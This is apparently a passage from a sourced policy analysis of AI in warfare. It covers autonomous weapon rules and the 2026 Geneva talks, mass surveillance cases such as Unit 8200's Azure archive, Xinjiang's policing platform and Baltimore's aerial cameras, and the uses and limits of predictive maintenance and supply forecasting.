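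| Autonomous search | The area, the time limit and the type of target | Which objects to attack, and when |

One drone may have several of these modes of operation, and jamming can switch it from one to another. Under supervised autonomy, a person can stop an attack only while the link to the drone works. If jamming cuts the link, the drone is in effect searching autonomously, unless its designers have made it abort.

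People often offer reassurance about a weapon by saying there is "a human in the loop." The phrase describes who makes a decision, but not what the work is for. Terminal guidance is a targeting use even when a person picks every target, because it guides the strike. Flying supplies is a logistical use even when the drone plans its own route, lands and returns without human help. Human approval of strikes matters for safety and for the law, but it doesn't resolve an engineer's objection to helping with them.

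### US Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, a phrase that never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

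Nobody has formally defined that standard. Tan notes that in 2016 American diplomats described it as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a weapon in the open sea may need less supervision than one in a town, but engineers cannot test a weapon against a standard this vague.

Under the 2023 text, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it.

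- An unarmed scout or supply drone is outside the directive, however autonomous it is.
- An attack drone with terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous if it only attacks what an operator has selected. The directive's testing and design rules apply, but the drone needs no senior review.
- If an update lets the same drone search for its own targets, it becomes an autonomous weapon and normally needs both approvals. The directive expressly covers modifications of existing weapons.
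- Some supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden attacks are exempt from senior review, provided that they select only objects and not people.

The first category is the difficult one because a scout drone that finds targets for artillery is used for targeting, but the directive doesn't cover it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. The directive would then cover these drones, but weapons rules could also apply to a lot of ordinary intelligence software.

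The directive also requires a weapon to end an attack or request more input from the operator if the attack cannot stay within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. A drone that has lost its link cannot request input, so it needs some way to end the attack by itself.

The boundary of "semi-autonomous" is blurred because the operator may select a specific group of targets instead of a single object. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one, or how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for a mistake. A supplier could describe this swarm as semi-autonomous in good faith, even though its software would choose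 which tank to attack and decide whether it belonged to the group.

It is hard to tell how much the senior review has restrained anyone. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it, and that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the process for urgent military need. Tan infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never said so directly. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the revised directive as a sign that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

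On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed on 3 September, so anyone relying on an exemption in the 2023 text may need to check for a newer version. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. This would make the standard harder for a future administration to drop, but would not make it more precise.

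### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They were due to decide whether to start negotiating a binding protocol at the review conference in Geneva, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026.

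Support was broad. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, describes a coalition of 50 states that included France, Germany and Brazil. Under an Irish-led plan, experts would have negotiated for 25 days and delivered a draft in 2027. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters by the middle of the conference. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules.

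Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes the closing hours of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

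Governments agreed on 21 November to draft a text, but they have not settled whether it will be binding or prohibit anything. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the work will continue until 2028. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. That may be right, but such a treaty could well lack Russia and the United States, whose weapons it would most need to cover.

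### Arguments about a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that responsibility is harder to establish when software selects the target. Investigators can ask a person who chose a target what they knew, but a commander who let software choose from everything in a search area may have known only that tanks were somewhere nearby. Supporters also hold that a machine should not decide to kill, however accurate it is. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

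Opponents say that existing law is enough. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of war. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it does not specify how much a commander must know about an individual target before releasing a drone to search for it. National rules can leave this open too, as the American directive does.

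The White House also argues that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. This could be true of terminal guidance, if the alternative is an unguided shell or a drone that crashes wherever it loses its link. The argument is weaker for autonomous search, because steering accurately towards a vehicle is a different task from judging whether it is a lawful target. A ban on autonomous search could still allow terminal guidance.

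Jamming gives opponents of a ban a better argument. If the enemy can block radio for the whole flight, a drone that needs an operator to pick a moving target may be useless, while one that searches by itself still works. An army that obeyed a ban could lose battles to one that did not, and the Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that competitors will choose to build such weapons. The argument is weaker if other means, such as a fibre-optic cable instead of radio, would keep a person in control without unacceptable drawbacks.

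Verification is probably the hardest problem for a ban. Unlike counting missiles, inspectors could not tell from the outside whether a drone waits for an operator's choice or makes its own, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. A ban would therefore be weaker as arms control between enemies, but it could still govern what companies offer for sale, what governments license, and what soldiers may refuse to do. States already accept the proportionality rule even though inspectors cannot see a commander's judgement there either.

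## Mass surveillance and its link to targeting

Software can propose a person as a target only if somebody has already collected information about that person. A drone crew watching a road gathers information on a few vehicles for a few hours. A system like Lavender, which its users say scored the residents of Gaza, needs records on nearly everyone there. Surveillance on that scale also does harm apart from air strikes, because the same records can help a government detain people or frighten them out of protesting.

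### What AI adds

States watched whole populations long before AI. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* lists the work units, residence permits and secret political files that the Chinese Communist Party has relied on since 1949. Such files took a long time to compile and were difficult to combine.

Software combines records by finding an identifier that they share. A phone company's record contains a phone number, a power company's record contains an address, and a camera's record contains only a picture. If all three lead to the same identity number, an official can combine them to trace one person's day. Face recognition is important because it links an unknown person in a video to an identifier, and computer-vision patents suggest that many inventors want to use it this way. A false match can put one person's movements into another person's file, where later matches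 build on the mistake.

AI also makes recordings searchable. Speech recognition turns calls into text, a translation model puts the text into the analyst's language, and a language model can then search by meaning instead of by keyword. *All Lawful Use*, a 2026 guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers, points out that a dissident could always evade a search for their name by not using it, but a language model could piece together hints from many messages. The model could even give every citizen a score for "presumed loyalty".

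The biggest change is in how much human labour surveillance requires. Israeli sources described one project's goal as storing a million calls an hour. If the average call lasts three minutes, that is 50,000 hours of audio every hour. Listening to all of it would take 50,000 people at any moment, or about 210,000 people working 40-hour weeks. No agency could hire that many, so agencies had to choose whom to listen to, which gave everyone else some protection in practice. Because that protection never depended on the law, it can disappear without any legal change.

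### Battlefields, occupied populations and citizens

The harm depends heavily on what the watchers can do to the people they watch.

| Who is under surveillance | What the watchers can do | Main harms |
|---|---|---|
| People and vehicles on a battlefield | Attack them | Death or injury, including by mistaken identity; loss of privacy for residents who stayed |
| An occupied population | Restrict, arrest or attack them | Loss of privacy, fear of dissent, detention and death |
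| A population abroad | Read their messages; occasionally attack them | Mostly loss of privacy; death for a few |
| A state's own residents | Restrict or arrest them | Loss of privacy, fear of dissent and detention; death more rarely |

People under occupation are the most exposed to mass surveillance, because a single authority may run the checkpoints, the prisons and the air force, and they cannot vote it out. Citizens can in principle go to court or change the government, but that is little help where the courts are not independent. Surveillance can deter dissent even if nobody looks at the data, since people may stay away from a protest because somebody might look later.

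According to Astral Codex Ten, US law permits mass surveillance of foreigners in their own countries but restricts it for Americans at home. A company that refuses only "domestic" surveillance makes the same distinction. A foreigner whose calls the government records loses as much privacy as an American would, though there are good reasons to worry especially about a government that watches its own voters.

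### Unit 8200 and Microsoft's cloud

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents.

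#### From suspects to everyone

The project grew out of a wave of stabbings in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in Israel's Central Command, concluded that traditional intelligence could not predict such attacks. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time".

At that point Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it had classed as suspects. Sariel took over the unit in 2021 and met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, late that year. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate, customised area within Azure, and the unit began storing the calls of millions of people. Another of the unit's systems, "noisy message", rated Palestinians' text messages by how dangerous they seemed.

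The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The investigation equates this to about 200 million hours of audio. That is about 58 megabytes an hour, roughly the rate of an ordinary music file. Phone audio needs at most half that, so the same space could hold at least twice as many hours of calls. But dozens of Israeli army units buy Microsoft's cloud services, and the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, so the figure is better evidence of storage capacity than of the number of calls.

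#### Arrests and air strikes

Three intelligence sources told the investigation that the unit's archive had helped plan lethal air strikes in Gaza and was often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when soldiers needed to arrest somebody but lacked a good enough reason, they found the excuse in the archive, and that almost nobody in the territories was still "clean". Sources also mentioned using it for blackmail and to justify a killing after the fact.

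That officer's account describes a danger specific to bulk archives. An official with years of everyone's calls on file can pick any person and search their calls for grounds for suspicion, and will probably find some. In an ordinary investigation, the suspicion comes first and prompts the search for evidence.

The Associated Press had reported a more direct link to targeting earlier in 2025. As SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* summarises the report, the military transcribes and translates intercepted calls and messages, then checks them against its own AI systems for choosing air-strike targets. If so, the same archive serves both surveillance and targeting, and a supplier that provides storage or translation for one also helps the other.

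The Israeli military replied that it works with companies under legally supervised agreements and follows international law. It later denied that Microsoft was helping or had ever helped it store or process data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's (2025) statement three months earlier that it supplied the Israeli defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation.

#### What Microsoft found

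Microsoft's first review, in May 2025, found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, but said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supported. After the August reports, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

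On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the evidence this review had found so far supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions of an unnamed unit in the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services.

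The reviewers never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They worked from business records such as accounts, emails and internal documents. Their findings confirm that the ministry used the storage and the AI services, but not that the files were recordings of phone calls or that anyone used them to choose a target. Those claims still rest on anonymous sources and leaked documents. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

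#### What it left running

Most of Microsoft's business with the military continued. SecurityWeek reports that the military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the unit from moving the work to one of them. Hossam Nasr, one of the employees who lost their jobs or were arrested after protests against the contracts, called the decision an unprecedented win but said it affected only a small subset of services to one unit. Smith said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

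Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final account from June 2026, left the findings unchanged. According to the summary, the ministry still receives software, professional services, cloud services and AI, again including translation. Cybersecurity is easy to defend as a separate, protective use, but translation is harder to defend because the same service can handle an equipment manual or an intercepted call, and Microsoft does not look at the text. The company also promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, new reviews when circumstances change, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

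In a joint letter of May 2026, the digital-rights group EFF and others asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. Reports soon followed that the company had fired the head of its Israeli business, but The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes that the final account does not mention staff departures. A new complaint concerns different data. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that two advocacy groups say a whistleblower's evidence links data at the Dutch site to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use.

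The cut-off probably did little to reduce the surveillance itself. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli press reports that the unit expected the move and had backed up its data. The ministry apparently planned to move to a competing cloud. Military officials said that their capabilities were undamaged, though they would have reason to say so whether or not it was true. But one of +972 Magazine's sources said that the unit could have bought its own servers for much less, which suggests that Microsoft made the archive easier to build but was not indispensable.

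Berger still thinks suppliers can be an important check, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and an agency that has just failed to prevent an attack is unlikely to restrain itself. But agencies may respond by avoiding outside suppliers, and then nobody outside the government could cut off their services. It is also unclear how far a supplier should go. Berger asks whether Microsoft should worry about Word and Excel too if it objects to the surveillance and not just to hosting it.

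### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathered data about residents and flagged those it classed as potential threats. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' phone app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it.

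Officers used the app to enter personal details, report suspicious behaviour, and receive orders to investigate people the platform had flagged. The details included the colour of a person's car and their height in centimetres, and the system linked them all to the person's identity number. It also tracked the location of phones, identity cards and vehicles.

Much of what the platform treated as suspicious was ordinary and legal, such as avoiding the front door, not socialising with neighbours, or using more electricity than "normal". Its app listed 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp, and told officers to investigate the relatives of people who had obtained a new phone number. Some of the people the platform flagged were sent to political education camps. Human Rights Watch considered credible the estimates that these camps held up to a million people. Checkpoints restricted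 how far other flagged people could travel.

Little of this needs advanced AI. A rule that flags high electricity use is a simple comparison, and officials collected many of the details by visiting people's homes. The platform was powerful because it linked everything to one number and sent the results to people who could make arrests. A reviewer who looks only for advanced models could easily miss such a system.

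The authorities said they were fighting terrorism, and there had been attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi. But most of the behaviour on the list had no clear connection with violence. Human Rights Watch could not log in to the platform or reach its servers, so its analysis is strong evidence of what officers were told to look for but weaker evidence of how the central system weighed it. The app dates from 2017, and the platform may have changed a great deal since.

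The supplier belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a large state-owned military contractor. Human Rights Watch asked foreign governments to respond with sanctions and export controls.

### Aerial cameras over Baltimore

In 2020 Baltimore's police adopted a method that the US Air Force had used in Iraq and Afghanistan, recording a whole area from the air and replaying the footage to trace movements. Their Aerial Investigation Research programme used several planes from the company Persistent Surveillance Systems. According to EPIC's *4th Circuit Rules That Baltimore Warrantless Aerial Surveillance Program Violates Fourth Amendment* (2021), the cameras captured 32 square miles every second and let police follow people for up to 12 hours a day.

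Community activists sued under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches. They lost at first. *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021) explains that two of three appeal judges thought the programme acceptable because it showed people only as "pixelated dots" near the scenes of violent crimes and could not identify anyone.

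The full appeals court reversed this by eight votes to seven on 24 June 2021. It held that the police could deduce too much from the full record of a person's movements, so looking at the data was a search and required a warrant. For example, a dot that leaves the same house every morning and enters the same office almost certainly represents someone who lives in one and works in the other, and an address book may supply the name. Low resolution therefore does little to keep people anonymous if the recording goes on long enough.

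Justia's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) records that the six-month aerial pilot had already ended, the city had not renewed it, and the police had deleted most of the data. The case continued because the police had kept the parts that proved useful. The ruling, which one judge's vote would have changed, is thus an obstacle to restarting such a programme.

### Data that the government can buy

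The Baltimore ruling concerned pictures the police had commissioned. Agencies can also buy data that companies have already collected for their own purposes, such as records of what people buy, read and install on their phones. According to Astral Codex Ten, US agencies are generally free to analyse such data in bulk.

The gap arises because the main legal safeguard applies to searches. The police need a court's permission to wiretap an American at home, but if a company sells them its records, they have not searched anyone in the usual legal sense. The post names one main exception, for certain phone location data, which comes from the 2018 Supreme Court decision in *Carpenter v. United States*. The government had demanded the records from phone companies in that case, so it is less clear how far the decision covers records that an agency buys.

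Suppose an agency buys advertising data on every adult in a city. Software joins the records by device and address, and a language model scores each resident on how likely they are to attend protests. This is mass surveillance, because the agency did not suspect any of these people of anything. Each step may well be lawful, so a company that promises to support only "lawful" uses has not ruled it out.

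The rules for intercepted messages leave gaps too. Agencies may not set out to collect Americans' messages in bulk, but they may keep those they pick up "incidentally" while looking for foreign ones, as long as they later search for particular people. Officials have also used words in unusual senses. A director of national intelligence said no when asked under oath whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The post explains that intelligence agencies use "collecting" to mean querying a database, not filling it.

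A Pentagon statement from February 2026 is difficult to interpret because it depends on what counts as mass surveillance. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. As Ford reported in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and added that this was illegal. He was largely right about the law if he meant searching everyone's intercepted messages at once, but if the phrase includes the use of bought data, much of such surveillance appears to be legal. In either case, the Pentagon's statement that it had no interest in mass surveillance is a weaker assurance than an agreement not to conduct it.

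The post's writers are not lawyers, though they consulted an expert on parts of their argument. They describe the law as of early 2026, which Congress can change. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush's lawyers claimed that he could order the mass collection of phone records without a warrant, and Congress eventually ended that programme with the USA FREEDOM Act.

### The security case for bulk collection

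The best reason to record everyone is that investigators cannot know in advance whose records they will need. After an attack, they may want to trace whom the attacker called in the previous month, which they can do only if somebody kept the call records. A second, technical reason is that messages travel through the internet mixed together, so an agency often cannot tell which are foreign until it has captured them.

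Several of +972 Magazine's sources insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives, for example by picking up people who said they wanted to become martyrs, but they gave no figures. Intelligence can also help find hostages, but raids to free them may be very deadly. Fortune reports that a raid in Rafah in February 2024 freed two Israelis and killed 60 Palestinians, and that one in Nuseirat that June freed four and killed at least 274.

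Predicting attacks is a much weaker argument for mass surveillance than tracing contacts afterwards. Suppose that 100 people in a population of five million are planning an attack, and that software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It raises about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 500 is correct. Sariel himself wrote that some attackers do not know a day earlier what they will do. Their calls up to that point would contain no sign of an attack.

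The surveillance also did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Berger cites critics who think that Unit 8200 relied too much on technology and treated speech-to-text software as a substitute for knowing Arabic. The failure suggests that more data is of limited value without people who can understand it, though the archive may have prevented smaller attacks that nobody heard about.

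One compromise is to keep the records but allow searches only for a named person and a stated reason. This preserves most of the records' value for tracing contacts and rules out scoring everybody. It works only if the agency obeys its own rules, and US inspectors general have repeatedly found abuses, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Telling reconnaissance from mass surveillance

Four questions help to place a project, and a supplier's engineers can answer most of them from the system itself.

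| Question | Bounded reconnaissance | Mass surveillance | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | People and vehicles at a named place | Everyone in a region or group | Data sources, and the number of people with a record |
| For how long? | Until the operation ends | Indefinitely | Deletion settings, including those for backups |
| On what suspicion? | Someone states a reason before collecting | Software looks for a reason afterwards | Whether a search requires a name and a reason |
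| Who receives the output? | The unit that asked for it | Police, border posts, targeting staff | User accounts and connections to other systems |

A reviewer needs all four answers. Baltimore's police used the aerial images to investigate particular crimes, but the planes recorded nearly everyone. A drone that watches one bridge records few people on any given day, but if the army keeps the video for years and adds face recognition, it will have a record of everyone who regularly crosses.

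The answers can also change after delivery, especially the last one. Giving new users access to an archive may take only a few new accounts, with no change to the model or the data. People on file may lose the right to travel if the new users are border guards. If targeting staff get access, the archive becomes part of targeting, and errors in it can lead to people being killed.

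## Logistics: maintenance, supply and planning

Most logistics systems keep records on engines, fuel and spare parts, unlike surveillance systems, which keep records on people. A company that refuses to work on air strikes or watch lists may therefore be willing to forecast an army's demand for tyres.

### How the main uses work

Mechanics can replace a part after it breaks, at fixed intervals, or when it shows signs of wear. The last approach is called predictive maintenance. Sensors on a helicopter's gearbox record vibration and temperature, and software compares the readings with those from healthy gearboxes and from gearboxes that later failed. The software then raises an alert or estimates how many flying hours remain. A mechanic inspects the gearbox and records what was wrong, which gives the software another example to learn from. A fixed limit on vibration can catch some faults without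 AI. Machine learning helps most when the warning sign is a combination of readings that each look normal.

Fuel demand is fairly easy to forecast. Planners multiply the number of vehicles by their expected hours and rate of consumption, then adjust for terrain and weather. Demand for spare parts is harder to forecast because units rarely order most of them. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026) states that the US Defense Logistics Agency handles five million items, 80 per cent of which average zero orders a year.

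Even a correct average is not enough to decide how many parts to pack. Suppose a unit will need an average of two fuel pumps a month, and pumps fail independently. If it packs two for the month, it has a 32 per cent chance of needing more. If it packs five, the chance falls below 2 per cent, but it will usually have several pumps left over.

Convoy routing, like other route planning, searches for the route with the smallest total weight, but the weights have to represent danger. If the chance of an ambush on road segment *i* is *pᵢ*, and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through is the product of the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). Engineers give each segment the weight −ln(1 − *pᵢ*) because logarithms turn the product into a sum. A road with two segments at 5 per cent each gives about a 90 per cent chance of arriving safely, so a longer road with one segment at 8 per cent, which gives a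 92 per cent chance, is the better choice. Planners still have to vary the route, because an enemy who sees every convoy take the safest road will wait there.

Staff scheduling software assigns people to shifts to leave as few jobs uncovered as possible, within rules about qualifications and rest. Assigning helicopters to medical evacuations is a similar problem, but there is much less time to solve it. Sending the nearest helicopter can be the wrong choice because it may leave a larger group of soldiers without evacuation cover. The software needs estimates of each casualty's condition, the flight times and the space in each hospital, and an error in any of these could lead to a death.

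Officials say in DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026) that most of the US Air Force's AI projects for maintenance are still experiments or market research. But the Air Force already uses forecasting software for some older engines, including those of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport.

### What the auditors found

The Pentagon first told its forces to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the forces still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts, though they reported some impressive results from limited use.

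| Equipment | Result reported by the armed forces |
|---|---|
| Army Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million in costs avoided over six years; 5,324 maintenance hours freed |
| Army Chinook helicopters | $24 million in costs avoided; 6,237 maintenance hours freed |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | About 29 emergency landings avoided |
| Navy F/A-18 jets and related aircraft | About 80 per cent fewer episodes in which pilots were impaired by problems such as lack of oxygen |
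| Eight Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | $1.2 million in costs avoided in less than two years |

Sensors on an Apache helicopter once detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. An Army commander said finding the fault may have saved two lives and the aircraft.

"Costs avoided" are the difference between what a force spent and what it estimates it would have spent, so the figure depends on a guess about which parts would have broken. The Black Hawk figure is nine times the Chinook figure even though the Army freed fewer hours of work on the Black Hawk, so labour can explain little of it. Army aviation officials told GAO they could give examples of success but lacked the data to prove that predictive maintenance had improved readiness. The Navy's 80 per cent fall followed a rise from 13 episodes in 2010 to 165 in 2017. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, and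 other safety measures may have contributed.

The Apache case is good evidence that sensors can catch a dangerous fault, but one case doesn't show that they save money across a whole fleet. To show that, the forces would also have to count the cost of the sensors, the analysts and any good parts that mechanics replaced too early. As of January 2026, GAO listed nine of its 16 recommendations as implemented. The Navy had adopted measurable goals for judging the results, but the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps had not.

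A correct forecast is also little use if the unit cannot get the part. At the time of the audit, the Air Force office that led this work had no authority to increase stocks of spare parts, and the armed forces had only begun to let units order replacements before parts broke.

Supply forecasting has a mixed record too. Bella puts the accuracy of the Defense Logistics Agency's published forecast at 47 per cent, three points worse than assuming that past demand will repeat. One problem is that the agency may see a single order for 130 parts each quarter when soldiers are using ten a week. The Army therefore shared its consumption data for the Bradley fighting vehicle. In simulations, this raised accuracy by 8 per cent for items in frequent demand, but almost 80 per cent of items showed no improvement. These weak results are more credible because Bella wants the agency to use more machine learning.

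### Why logistics seems the mildest use

Logistics usually does well on the tests of reversibility and time to check, because a mechanic can open the gearbox and a clerk can cancel an order before any harm is done. The US Army's new maintenance assistant shows how engineers can build on these strengths. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the first version often invented answers. The developers then made it find and quote passages from digitised manuals, and it invented fewer answers as a result. Soldiers can also use it to record faults, and supervisors decide what level of repair is necessary.

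A bad forecast mostly endangers the army's own soldiers, so the army has a strong reason to find its mistakes. It may have less reason to look for a mistake that killed foreign civilians. Logistical errors can still be serious. A false alarm about the Apache's gearbox would have led to an unnecessary inspection, but a missed fault could have killed the crew.

### What better logistics makes possible

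A more serious objection is that better logistics lets a force do more of everything else it does. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time American F-35 fighters could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The programme aims for 80 per cent by 2030. In a fleet of 800, reaching that target would make about 288 more jets available at any time. Getting the same gain at the 2025 availability rate would require buying roughly 650 extra jets. Maintenance software that helped reach the target would contribute equally whether the jets defended an ally or attacked a country without justification.

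A 2023 RAND study, which Bella quotes, attributed Russia's failures in its invasion of Ukraine to poor planning. If that is right, a company that had sold the Russian army good planning software beforehand could have done Ukraine great harm without working on any weapons. Logistics still differs from targeting, because the supplier would not have helped choose whom to attack. But the potential for harm means that a reviewer of a logistics contract should spend more time examining the customer and its wars than the code.

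Logistics also tends to get less scrutiny, in line with Grand-Clément's warning that armies may adopt AI more readily where it is less visible. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons does not cover parts-forecasting software. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That shortage affects oversight of every kind of use, but with so few staff the office will probably review weapons before logistics systems.

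Decisions that are easy to check individually can be difficult to check in large numbers. In March 2025 the Defense Logistics Agency changed its estimates of suppliers' delivery times for 165,000 items on a model's recommendation. Checking each item for one minute would have taken 2,750 hours. Bella says that the agency made exceptions where staff objected, after "countless late night phone calls". These objections provided a real check, but probably worked best for items that somebody already cared about.

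### Where logistics becomes targeting

In 2023 the Israeli military was using a system called Fire Factory, which Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) describes as part of organising "wartime logistics". The system uses data on approved targets to calculate how much ammunition each attack needs, assign thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. The Japan Times (2023) adds that human operators vet the individual targets and the raid plans. Even with human approval, this is a targeting use, because the software ranks targets and matches weapons to them, which is part of the targeting cycle. Deciding how many bombs a depot should hold would be logistics, because it doesn't require a list of targets.

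Maintenance AI used only on attack aircraft is harder to classify. It is still a logistical use, since finding a worn engine part does not help anyone decide whom to strike. But a contract that covers only bombers supports little except bombing, and Walzer would count it among the things soldiers need to fight. Maintenance contracts can also expand to include combat aircraft. The Air Force plans to extend its engine software from trainers and transports to the F100 fighter engine, and separately expects to have AI maintenance tools for the B-52 bomber within a year. A supplier that agreed to help maintain trainers should decide separately whether to help maintain bombers.

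A supply-route model needs little change to become a targeting tool. If an analyst enters the enemy's depots, front-line positions and remaining bridges, the model's best route predicts where enemy lorries will drive, and a drone crew can then search that road. Both uses rely on the same path-finding code, so a reviewer has to check whose depots are on the map and whether intelligence staff have accounts on the system.

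### General support and support for one operation

The ICRC separates the conduct of hostilities from the general war effort, which includes repairing roads, ports and railways outside any concrete military operation. Such work only maintains or builds up a force's capacity to do harm. A reviewer can apply this legal distinction to software by asking whether the force would still need the software's output if the commander cancelled a particular operation.

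| Service | Needed in any circumstances | Tied to one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Repairs in order of wear | Repairs in the order that tomorrow's strike requires |
| Fuel | Monthly deliveries to a base | A fuel point for the helicopters in one attack |
| Munitions | Keeping a depot at its usual level | Loading weapons for listed targets |
| Routing | Regular deliveries to a garrison | Moving an assault force to its starting position |
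| Staff | Rosters that allow for rest and training | Choosing crews for a particular raid |
| Medical evacuation | Standing cover for a region | Helicopters on standby for one attack |

The test measures how closely work is connected to an operation, not how wrong the work is. Helicopters on standby for one attack are closely connected to it, but they are there to save the wounded. Routine fuel deliveries to an army of occupation count as general support even if the occupation is unjust. The test is also less useful when an army exists mainly to fight one war, since almost all its general support then serves that war.

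The software's inputs are usually the best evidence of whether it supports general maintenance or a particular attack. General maintenance needs hours of use and sensor readings, but not a target list or the start time of an attack. Connections to command systems deserve attention because they can carry data both ways. Lawrence reports that the US Army is developing repair forecasts as part of its Next Generation Command and Control programme. Software that tells a commander how many tanks are working provides general support, but it becomes part of an operation if the commander's attack plan determines which tanks mechanics repair first.

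### Wrong records and stranded units

Outdated data can leave a deployed unit with the wrong spare parts, as happened with the F-35. In 2018 the US Marine Corps sent F-35s to sea aboard the USS *Wasp* with a package of 886 spare parts, 382 of which did not initially fit the aircraft on board. GAO explained in 2019 that buyers drew up such packages at least two or three years in advance, while the programme kept modifying the jets. The Air Force had a similar problem with a deployment to Japan and had to send older, less advanced F-35s that matched its parts. A better forecasting model would not have helped if it had used the same outdated list of aircraft.

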